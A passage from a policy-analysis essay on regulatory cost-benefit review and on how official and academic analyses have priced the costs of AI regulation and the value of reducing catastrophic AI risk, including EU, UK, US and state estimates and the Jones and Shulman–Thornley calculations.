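| Treasury | $128.6 billion | None of its 118 actions was a rulemaking, and many withdrew tax guidance on laws that Congress had long since repealed |
| Homeland Security | $47.7 billion | The actions included rescinding security standards for chemical plants that had lapsed in July 2023 |
| Health and Human Services | $19.3 billion | The actions included a yearly update of Medicare payments that the law requires anyway |

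The standards for chemical plants were meant to stop terrorists from attacking the plants or stealing dangerous chemicals, so they were a defence against a rare disaster. Congress had let them expire almost two years before the department formally removed them. The removal could have saved money only for firms that were still complying, and if there were any, it may also have removed some protection. The budget counts the savings but not any loss of protection.

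Nobody outside the government can check the total without the calculations for each action, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center wants OIRA to publish. The centre does accept that the administration slowed new rules. Agencies issued 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, compared with 129 in 2024. Outgoing administrations hurry to finish their rules, so the first years of earlier presidential terms are a fairer comparison. Agencies issued 70 such rules in President Biden's first year, 54 in President Obama's and 23 in the first year of Trump's first term.

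The cap has become less prominent since then. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*, the government's 2026 regulatory agenda forecasts $1.5 trillion in savings but does not highlight the ten-for-one rule. OMB has also fallen behind on its reports to Congress, which cover benefits as well as costs. The latest is an incomplete draft for fiscal year 2023.

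### The case for a cap

President Trump's economic advisers defend regulatory budgets in the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform*. They argue that an agency with a limited allowance will choose the rules that do the most good per dollar of cost, and will have a reason to look for old rules that no longer work. They also argue that a cap saves private resources, which speeds up growth and innovation and leaves future generations richer and better able to pay for worthwhile rules. The advisers add that agencies analyse rules one at a time and so miss their combined burden on an industry.

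The point about old rules is sound, since agencies rarely check what a rule has achieved. The combined burden of rules is also a real problem. Martin and Pindyck found a similar problem with catastrophes, where policies that each pass a cost-benefit test alone may not all be worth adopting together. Growth can also make a society safer, because richer countries can afford better hospitals and stronger buildings.

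The argument about doing the most good for each dollar works only if agencies know how much good each rule does. Suppose an agency has an allowance of $50 million a year and must choose between the disaster rule and a workplace rule that costs the same and prevents $90 million of well-documented injuries. At a probability of 1 in 500, the disaster rule is slightly better. But if nobody can defend that probability, the agency will choose the workplace rule. That is a reasonable way to use a fixed allowance, but an agency that always chose this way would never adopt the disaster rule. A negative allowance is harder to defend as a way to do the most good for each dollar, because it excludes even excellent rules unless the agency finds savings elsewhere.

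The cap may restrain agencies less than its wording suggests. The $50 million rule would cost about a third of 1 percent of the savings OIRA reported for fiscal 2025. An administration that wanted the rule could fit it under the cap, or OMB's director could approve it. The cap does more to discourage agencies whose rules the White House does not particularly want.

### Independent agencies and reviewers abroad

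Executive Order 14215, issued in 2025, brought independent agencies, which Congress had set up to be less subject to the president, under OIRA's review. Clark's guidance gave the agencies until 21 April 2025 to comply fully. They must submit rules, guidance documents and notices asking the public for information. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt.

Several of these agencies, including the NRC and the regulators of banks and electricity transmission, deal with rare disasters. When the NRC's commissioners considered filters for reactors, they could overrule their staff's recommendation without asking OIRA. To require filters by regulation today, they would need clearance from OIRA, whose reviewers would also check whether the regulation was consistent with the president's priorities.

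Supporters of the change can point out that independent agencies had often done less economic analysis than other agencies, and can argue that rules for banks and reactors should meet the same standard as rules for power plants. Obama's jobs council had also wanted OIRA to review independent agencies, but it asked for more staff to do the work. But the change also makes it easier for a president to stop a precaution that is unpopular now and whose benefits would come only after he has left office. Preventing that is one reason to make an agency independent.

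Reviewers in Europe have a narrower task. The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, founded in 2015, reads the impact assessments that accompany major proposals and publishes an opinion on each. A proposal normally needs a positive opinion to go ahead, and after two negative ones it can proceed only if the Commission's political leaders decide it should. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, created in 2009, has rated whether the evidence in government impact assessments is fit for purpose, but ministers can proceed whatever it concludes. Neither body coordinates comments from other ministries or negotiates the text of a rule, so they have fewer ways to delay a rule in private. Because their opinions are published, outsiders can also see what the reviewers thought was wrong.

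Britain has also used regulatory budgets, and for several years it told departments to remove more regulatory cost than they added. OIRA cites British and Canadian practice to support its decision to count small deregulatory actions.

### Asking OIRA to look for missing rules

All these offices act only after somebody else proposes a rule. Michael Livermore, a law professor, argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that this is the main reason cost-benefit analysis does so little about catastrophes. At 1 in 500, the rule in the running example easily passes the usual test, but nobody will apply the test unless an agency first decides to work on the problem. Livermore therefore thinks that reforming OIRA's procedures matters more than reforming the method.

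Officials rarely earn more by issuing more rules, while every major rule brings years of analysis, political criticism and the risk of losing in court. Inaction carries few of these risks, and judges seldom order an agency to act. Livermore calls the view that agencies tend to regulate as much as they can a caricature. If that view were right, it would be enough for OIRA to review only what agencies propose, because it would reject the bad rules and all the good ones would get through.

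He expects agencies to neglect catastrophes in particular. Responsibility for many of them is divided among several agencies or assigned to none. Most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote. A yearly risk of one in a million looks negligible to a politician, though over 50,000 years it adds up to about 5 percent. People also tend to ignore very small probabilities, or to avoid thinking about horrors they feel unable to prevent. He acknowledges that people overestimate dangers that are vivid or that they especially dread, which can have the opposite effect.

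Under his proposal, OIRA would lead a government-wide search for measures that would reduce catastrophic risks and be worth their cost. It would consult other agencies and the public, and consider research funding and new laws as well as regulations. The proposal has precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies a dozen "prompt letters" suggesting action, including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats. Under Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules at the White House's request and identified several hundred possible reforms. Clark's guidance still lists prompt letters among OIRA's powers, so a willing administrator could begin immediately.

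Livermore admits that OIRA is already overworked and says Congress would need to give it more money. The search would also require estimates of how likely each catastrophe is, which agencies already find difficult to produce. He believes many useful measures would pass under existing methods. Break-even analysis could identify some of them, especially cheap measures against very large losses. OIRA might also look hardest for the risks that interest the president, to whom it answers.

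In 2026, Leiserson proposed ending OIRA's substantive review of tax and transfer rules, arguing in part that it delays them without producing useful advice. Transfer rules made up roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA review between 2002 and 2023, so this change could give its analysts more time for rules that prevent physical harm.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute asks the government to label every deregulatory rule in its published agenda and to list important guidance documents there. It also objects that reviewers look for market failures when government intervention often causes the harm, and proposes a congressional Office of Political Failure Analysis that might eventually replace OMB's review. Unlike Livermore's review, which would look for harm that no rule yet prevents, this office would look for harm caused by existing rules.

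## What official analyses of AI rules have counted

Livermore complained that nobody proposes rules against catastrophes. Governments have proposed several such rules for AI since 2021, often with an estimate of compliance costs. Few of the accompanying analyses put a monetary value on the harm the rules would prevent, and none estimates the probability of a catastrophe or its monetary cost.

### The EU's 2021 estimate

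The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or manages public utilities. The Commission's impact assessment, in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated, estimates the cost of these duties for an average system that costs €170,000 to develop. Analysts estimated how long each task would take and multiplied the hours by the average wage in the information and communication sector.

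| Duty | Cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Checking data | €2,763 | Developer |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Developer |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Developer |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Only developers that skip normal testing |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User |

Together, the first three duties cost just under €11,000. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or roughly 4 to 5 percent of the development cost. It then took the highest forecast of European investment in AI for 2025, €65 billion, and assumed that 5 to 15 percent of it would go to high-risk systems. The total was €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus around €100 million for outside verification.

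The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) describes the benefits only in words, as smaller risks to safety and rights, legal certainty for developers and more trust among customers. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces the draft's summary table, which marks "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable". The board rejected the first draft. It approved the second but still complained that the cost figures lacked a clear justification. It did not ask for a figure for the benefits either time.

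A footnote in the assessment cites an earlier study by the European Parliament's research service, which estimated that having one European framework instead of many national ones would add €294.9 billion to output by 2030. This estimate is unrelated to accidents.

Giving no number is defensible for discrimination by hiring software, but harder to defend for the failure of a public utility, since economists routinely value the resulting deaths and damage. The Commission could at least have calculated a break-even point. At the top of the Commission's range, with verification included, the Act would cost €600 million a year. Preventing about 60 deaths a year would offset that cost if the value of a statistical life is €10 million.

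The Commission's figures also do not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Parliament and the member states added those duties in negotiations after the assessment.

### How the estimate grew to €31 billion

Three months after the proposal, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Benjamin Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

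His figure and the Commission's both came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which outside consultants wrote. The five duties in the table above cost €29,277 in total, or 17 percent of €170,000. The higher of two market forecasts in the impact assessment implies that Europeans would invest €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025. Seventeen percent of that is €30.9 billion.

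The Brussels research institute CEPS, which had led the study, objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). Mueller had applied the cost to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. He had also assumed that companies did none of the required work already. Correcting these two errors changes the total enormously. (The last row uses 4.5 percent, the middle of the Commission's range.)

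| Investment covered | Cost as a share of it | Total on the higher forecast | Total on the lower forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 percent | €30.9 billion | €13.4 billion |
| 10 percent | 17 percent | €3.1 billion | €1.3 billion |
| 10 percent | 4.5 percent | €0.8 billion | €0.4 billion |

Mueller also counted the wrong five years. The Act became law in 2024, and its high-risk duties were scheduled to start in August 2026, so no company had to meet them during that period.

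Mueller's argument was stronger on quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a company checks its own work. CEPS estimated that building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff left this out because most AI companies already had such a system, and said that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). For a small company without one, however, even the cheapest system costs more than the €170,000 product it is meant to cover, and more than the €174,000 in value that, by the Commission's figures, the average small or medium-sized European firm adds in a year. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, noted that the Commission had dropped some of the CEPS study's cost categories, and that Mueller had missed this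 difference.

Mueller's total also omits what may be the largest costs. In a summary published under the same title, ITIF (2021) mentions deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and entrepreneurs leaving Europe, and calls these costs unquantifiable, almost the same word the Commission had used for the Act's benefits.

### The savings from postponing the Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify and delay parts of the Act in its "Digital Omnibus on AI" (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says the wider package of digital measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That sum includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity rules. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings*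 attributes savings of €225 million a year to simpler documentation for smaller companies.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moves one group of high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and another to 2 August 2028. The delay for the first group is 16 months.

Companies would save about €130 million to €670 million over the 16 months, based on the Commission's 2021 figures. The saving could reach €4.4 billion based on an estimate from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. That €3.3 billion is close to what the Commission had calculated for a much broader law covering every AI system.

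These are all cost savings for companies, with nothing subtracted for the protection people lose while the duties are postponed. The Commission had said in 2021 that this protection could not be quantified, so it had no earlier figure to subtract. A working paper from the Council of the European Union refers readers to a Commission staff document for the supporting analysis.

There is a reasonable case for the delay, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and a company that has to guess may spend more and protect people less. The delay therefore probably loses less protection than 16 months of a law that works as intended would provide. But even a small loss could matter. If the delay saves €130 million, preventing 13 deaths over those 16 months would have been worth as much.

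### Lost sales in the British model

The British government commissioned a broader estimate from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The resulting report, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), models how two hypothetical regimes would change the size of the British AI market. In one, the government sets up a new AI regulator, and in the other it adapts the rules of existing regulators. The model includes compliance spending, sales lost when the government bans a product, and investment lost when companies are unsure what the rules will be. It also includes the extra sales if customers come to trust AI more.

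Bans reduced the market's value far more than any other measure did, while greater trust could offset a large part of the other costs. The consultants warned that the true cost might be higher, because AI firms are unusually productive, other industries depend on their products, and the model left out research and development.

This is closer to a full cost-benefit analysis than the EU's method is, because it counts some of what people lose when a rule blocks a technology. But lost sales are only a rough measure of that loss. A customer who can't buy a banned product may buy something nearly as good, and if the product was harmful, the ban was meant to end its sales.

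Frontier Economics judged that it was not yet possible to quantify the benefit of preventing harm. It discussed discrimination and manipulation qualitatively, and warned readers that it would be "tempting to only look at the quantitative analysis". The report's background chapter mentions catastrophe only in a footnote about Elon Musk's 2017 warning of an "existential risk".

### Hours of paperwork in Washington and Sacramento

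In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies developing very large AI models or computing clusters report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The rule would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies would have to report, and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year doing so, or 333 hours each if there were 15.

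It did not convert the hours into dollars, but at $100 an hour they would cost $500,000 a year. Trade associations told the department that the estimate was much too low, and the head of one payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). At the upper figure, 15 companies would together spend about $12 million a year.

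Even then, the reports would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster by about 1 in 8,000. But a report can help prevent a disaster only if an official reads it and can act on it, and the proposal gave the department no power to stop a model. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal, and the rule never took effect.

California's privacy agency proposed rules that would affect much more of the economy. Businesses would have to assess the privacy risks of some uses of personal data, undergo cybersecurity audits, and let people opt out when software makes important decisions about them, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. When a California agency expects a regulation to affect the state's economy by more than $50 million in a year, it must commission a full economic assessment. The state's Department of Finance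 comments on the assessment and the agency must respond, but unlike OIRA, the department cannot block the regulation.

| Part of the rules | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| Automated decisions | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |

The economic assessment estimates that a risk assessment would take 120 hours, based on what people in the industry said. At $56.40 an hour, that comes to $6,768 per business. The economists did not know how many of the state's 52,326 covered businesses would need one, so the assessment averages the totals for a quarter, half and all of them. For automated decisions, it assumes 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, based on the economists' own understanding of the rules.

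They also put a money value on one benefit, the cybercrime that the audits would prevent, which is common enough to leave records.

### Asking language models for the cost

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspected officials were underestimating compliance costs. He prompted three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would need to comply in the first year.

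| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Commerce Department, reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

(For risk assessments, Rinehart gives one range for Claude and Grok together.)

*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) says the models' estimates of compliance costs were usually close to official ones for the first year and much higher afterwards. Rinehart had earlier concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did, which is wrong for the first year. ChatGPT's first-year estimates were below the official figure for the Commerce Department's rule and mostly below it for automated decisions. The models' estimates were more clearly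 above the official ones for later years. Officials expected a California business to spend 18 to 36 hours a year keeping its risk assessments current, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 hours and the other two models 150 to 240.

His ten-year totals appear to be ten times too high. He calculates from the official figures that risk assessments would cost between $4 billion and $7 billion over a decade. Those figures are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or no more than $765 million in total even before discounting. His totals for automated decisions and those he derives from the models' hours seem to contain the same error.

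A test like this can identify work that officials forgot, such as retraining staff every year, but it cannot show that the officials were wrong, because nobody compared the models' answers with the hours any company actually spent. The models' estimates also differ widely. Claude's figure for the Commerce Department's rule is four times ChatGPT's, and when Rinehart tried four models on a later California bill about automated decisions, the highest ten-year cost estimate was 13 times the lowest. A model prompted to act as a compliance officer may also list every task such a person could conceivably do.

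A better test would use rules whose costs researchers have since measured, like those in the retrospective studies described earlier. The measurements would need to have been published after the models' training ended, because otherwise a model might reproduce the answer from its training data.

### What state legislators had in front of them

Legislatures do not have to do a cost-benefit analysis before passing a law on frontier AI. The presidential orders that require one bind federal agencies, and California's requirement binds state agencies.

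California's legislators receive a fiscal analysis of each bill, which covers costs to the government. The analysis of AB 1018, the automated-decisions bill that Rinehart tested, estimated that it would cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The state university's health system alone expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year afterwards. These figures were large because agencies use such software themselves. Few agencies develop frontier models, so a fiscal analysis of a frontier law will usually show a small cost, regardless of what developers pay or what disaster the law prevents.

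SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier AI models, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. It would have applied at first to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency and incident reporting, and argued from evidence about other industries without adding up costs and benefits. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

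New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315. Rinehart also ran his test on the RAISE Act, and the models estimated that a frontier company would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that, which he took to mean roughly one full-time employee.

### Thresholds of death and damage

The frontier AI laws define the disasters they are meant to prevent partly by size, which makes it look as if legislators had put a value on catastrophe.

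| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

Dividing the damage threshold by the victim threshold gives $10 million per victim under the RAISE Act, which happens to match a common value of a statistical life (VSL), and $20 million under SB 53. These figures are not valuations of life. Either threshold is enough by itself, so legislators never had to decide how many deaths equal a billion dollars. Both laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, and nobody in California argued for valuing a life at twice New York's figure. Governor Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought New York's law closer to California's.

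The thresholds determine which dangers a developer must plan for, and they also depend on the cause. SB 53 covers incidents in which a model gives expert help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes a thousand separate deaths among people who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice, though this does not imply that those deaths matter less than 51 deaths in one attack.

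A threshold also doesn't indicate how large a disaster is likely to be. A law that costs developers $10 million a year breaks even if it prevents one $1 billion incident every 100 years, or one $100 billion incident every 10,000 years. An analyst who treats the threshold as the typical loss could greatly underestimate the damage. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the smallest disaster cost $1 billion, but the average was several times that. The threshold can serve as a cautious minimum loss in a break-even analysis, but it doesn't show how probable a disaster is.

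### Compliance costs beside development spending

Rules for frontier models apply to only a few companies, and those companies spend very large sums. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favours stricter AI rules, compared compliance costs with that spending while the EU was negotiating the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of Article 28b, the European Parliament's version of those duties and the most demanding one under discussion.

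The researchers assumed that testing each model would take five extra staff at least three months, at San Francisco salaries. They added fees for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system, a figure based on the EU's earlier research. They compared the total with the cost of the chips, other hardware, energy and staff used to build the model.

| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
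|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34 percent |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42 percent |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22 percent |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07 percent |

Only ten private-sector models had used more than 10²⁴ operations at the time, so the total bill would have been less than €10 million.

The percentages depend on counting the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023, a twentieth of The Future Society's figure. On that basis, compliance costs would be about 1.5 percent of the training cost, which is still small.

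A more serious gap is that The Future Society estimated the cost of testing models but not the cost of fixing them. Article 28b would have required "appropriate levels" of safety, predictability and interpretability (how well people can understand why a model does what it does). A developer whose model failed might have had to retrain it or keep it off the market. The estimate includes a second round of outside evaluation after a failure, but not the repairs in between. It also leaves out the yearly cost of maintaining the quality management system. The final version of The Future Society's comparison was based on a draft of the law, so the shares do not describe the duties that the EU eventually adopted.

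The American figures are similarly small. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If a developer just above that threshold needed 2,810 hours to comply, the highest first-year estimate for the RAISE Act, and paid $250 an hour, it would spend about $700,000, or 0.14 percent of its revenue. The largest laboratories now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so their share would be below 0.01 percent.

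The cost of paperwork is therefore a weak argument against transparency laws for frontier developers, though delay could be a much stronger argument against rules that go further. If a new model would bring in $100 million a month and a rule held it back for one month, the developer could lose more than 100 times what it spends on the paperwork, although some customers would just buy later. Users would also lose a month of the model's benefits. The frontier estimates above include neither loss.

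Some evidence from privacy law suggests that such losses can be large. A working paper cited in the Institute's article found that the EU's data protection regulation drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and cut consumers' benefit from the app market by about a third. Small developers made many of those apps, and a law limited to companies with $500 million in revenue would spare them. A threshold based only on computing power protects small developers less over time, because smaller companies cross it as computing gets cheaper.

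### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

The Institute's article argues that if AI rules stay the same, complying with them should cost less in future than it does today, because AI systems will do much of the work. One of its two authors leans towards regulating AI and the other leans against it. They expect AI systems to test other models for dangerous abilities, look for security flaws, monitor for incidents, write the required reports and correspond with regulators.

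Automation would not remove every cost. People would still have to guard data centres and carry out tests that are valuable because humans do them. Better tools would not shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release. The article also accepts that regulation has costs beyond compliance, such as products that never reach the market. Automation would help small companies with complicated paperwork most, and would do little for a frontier laboratory, which already spends a tiny share of its budget on paperwork and has more to fear from delay.

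To avoid imposing costly rules too early, the article proposes "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once software can do the compliance work cheaply. One example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that would greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1 percent.

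The obvious danger is that the pathogen-making model arrives before the tool does. The article acknowledges this and concludes that a trigger's value depends on whether legislators worry more about acting too early or too late.

In the running example, suppose that AI tools will cut the rule's cost from $50 million a year to $10 million in three years' time. At a starting probability of 1 in 500, the rule prevents $100 million of expected loss a year, so waiting for the tools would forgo $150 million in net benefits. At 1 in 2,000, it prevents only $25 million a year. Adopting it now would lose $75 million over the three years, while adopting it afterwards would gain $15 million a year. The trigger gives the right result only if the probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000. The rule should start at once if the probability is higher, and it isn't worth having even with the tools if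 the probability is lower.

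## Estimates of what reducing catastrophic AI risk is worth

None of the official analyses put a price on an AI catastrophe. A few academics have tried, mostly by multiplying the chance of mass death by the value of a statistical life (VSL). Their estimates of how much reducing the risk is worth spending range from nothing to more than a fifth of national income.

### Jones's comparison with Covid

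In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the Covid response was not necessarily the right size.

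His second estimate uses the VSL. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 6 percent of GDP a year.

But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and no amount of spending may be able to do that. Jones therefore builds a model in which people give up part of their income for ten years and then face a single chance of extinction. Without any spending, the chance is 1 percent. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. If z is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then:

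remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^z

Jones calculates the level of spending at which the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. In his baseline, this is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
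| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the runs. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

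### A problem with the units

In the baseline, a simple check shows that people would pay more than twice what the safety is worth to them. Giving up 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 a person if income equals the $56,000 a year that Jones uses for consumption (in his model, people consume whatever they don't spend on safety). In return, each person's risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million.

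Jones appears to mix units. He measures the value of life in years of income, but his formula counts ten years of sacrifice as one. By his own test, some spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP removes (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3. Without the factor of 10, it is 0.3, and the optimal spending is zero.

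With that correction, the formula gives zero spending until the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and gives 15.8 percent of GDP again when the risk is 10 percent. A 10 percent risk is not an extreme estimate, since the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His headline result therefore holds for readers who accept the higher estimates, but not at the 1 percent risk he used.

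The recommended spending depends most on how much risk the money is assumed to remove. If spending a year's GDP removed 99 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the corrected formula would put recommended spending at about 2 percent of GDP a year even at a risk of 1 percent. Jones has no evidence for either figure. His formula also makes the first $300 billion only slightly more effective than the next, whereas in a small field the first few billion might achieve far more than later spending. On the other hand, a commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that safety researchers often accuse one another of making the risk worse, and worried about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do.

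### When the gains from AI could justify the risk

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much risk people should accept for AI's possible benefits. Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the start.

The answer depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. In the model, a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it. With risk aversion of 2, the value of a year is

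7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That equals 6 now, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. Jones discounts future years at 2 percent, half of it for the yearly chance of dying. All future years together are then worth 325 without AI and about 342 with it. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk: 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
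|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

When risk aversion is close to 1, people keep benefiting substantially from getting richer, and a one-in-three chance of extinction can look acceptable. Economists mostly use higher values, at which wealth alone justifies little risk. The gain from longer lives, however, does not fade as people get richer, because medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away. But the last column assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

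These limits compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that safety work might lower the risk and that waiting for it could be best. A society that would accept a 29 percent risk if the only alternative were never using AI should still pay to bring the risk down to 5 percent. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and many would disagree.

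### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on catastrophic risks than governments do now. Its case doesn't depend on the enormous number of people who might live in future, as some other advocates' arguments do.

Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade. They assume such a disaster would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one this decade is then about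 1 percent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They list measures that the US government could take, including early detection of new pathogens, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They put the cost at under $400 billion over ten years and assume that the whole package lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points:

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives

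181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for the VSL, and 7 percent is the higher of the two standard discount rates. Even so, the package's benefits exceed its cost by about $246 billion. Around 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent), the benefit is $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

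The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining 1,000 worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is a judgement, but it has some room for error because the package breaks even at 0.06 points. The assumption is also far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion would remove less than 0.005 points of risk.

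A package can also pass a cost-benefit test when some of its parts would fail on their own. Pandemic measures account for over 90 percent of the itemized cost, and Shulman and Thornley can defend those without forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion over the decade. On the cautious figures, that part breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, but there is no record of past AI disasters to help show that it would.

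The case for this spending is weaker outside the United States. A country with a fifth of the US population and a value of a statistical life a fifth as high would gain a twenty-fifth as much, or $26 billion, from the same $400 billion of spending. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost. That would require an agreement, and each country has some reason to let the others pay.

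Martin and Pindyck had earlier found that decisions about separate catastrophes affect one another, and *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (2017) extends that finding to deaths. This interdependence matters for spending on the scale of Jones's baseline, but hardly for $40 billion a year.

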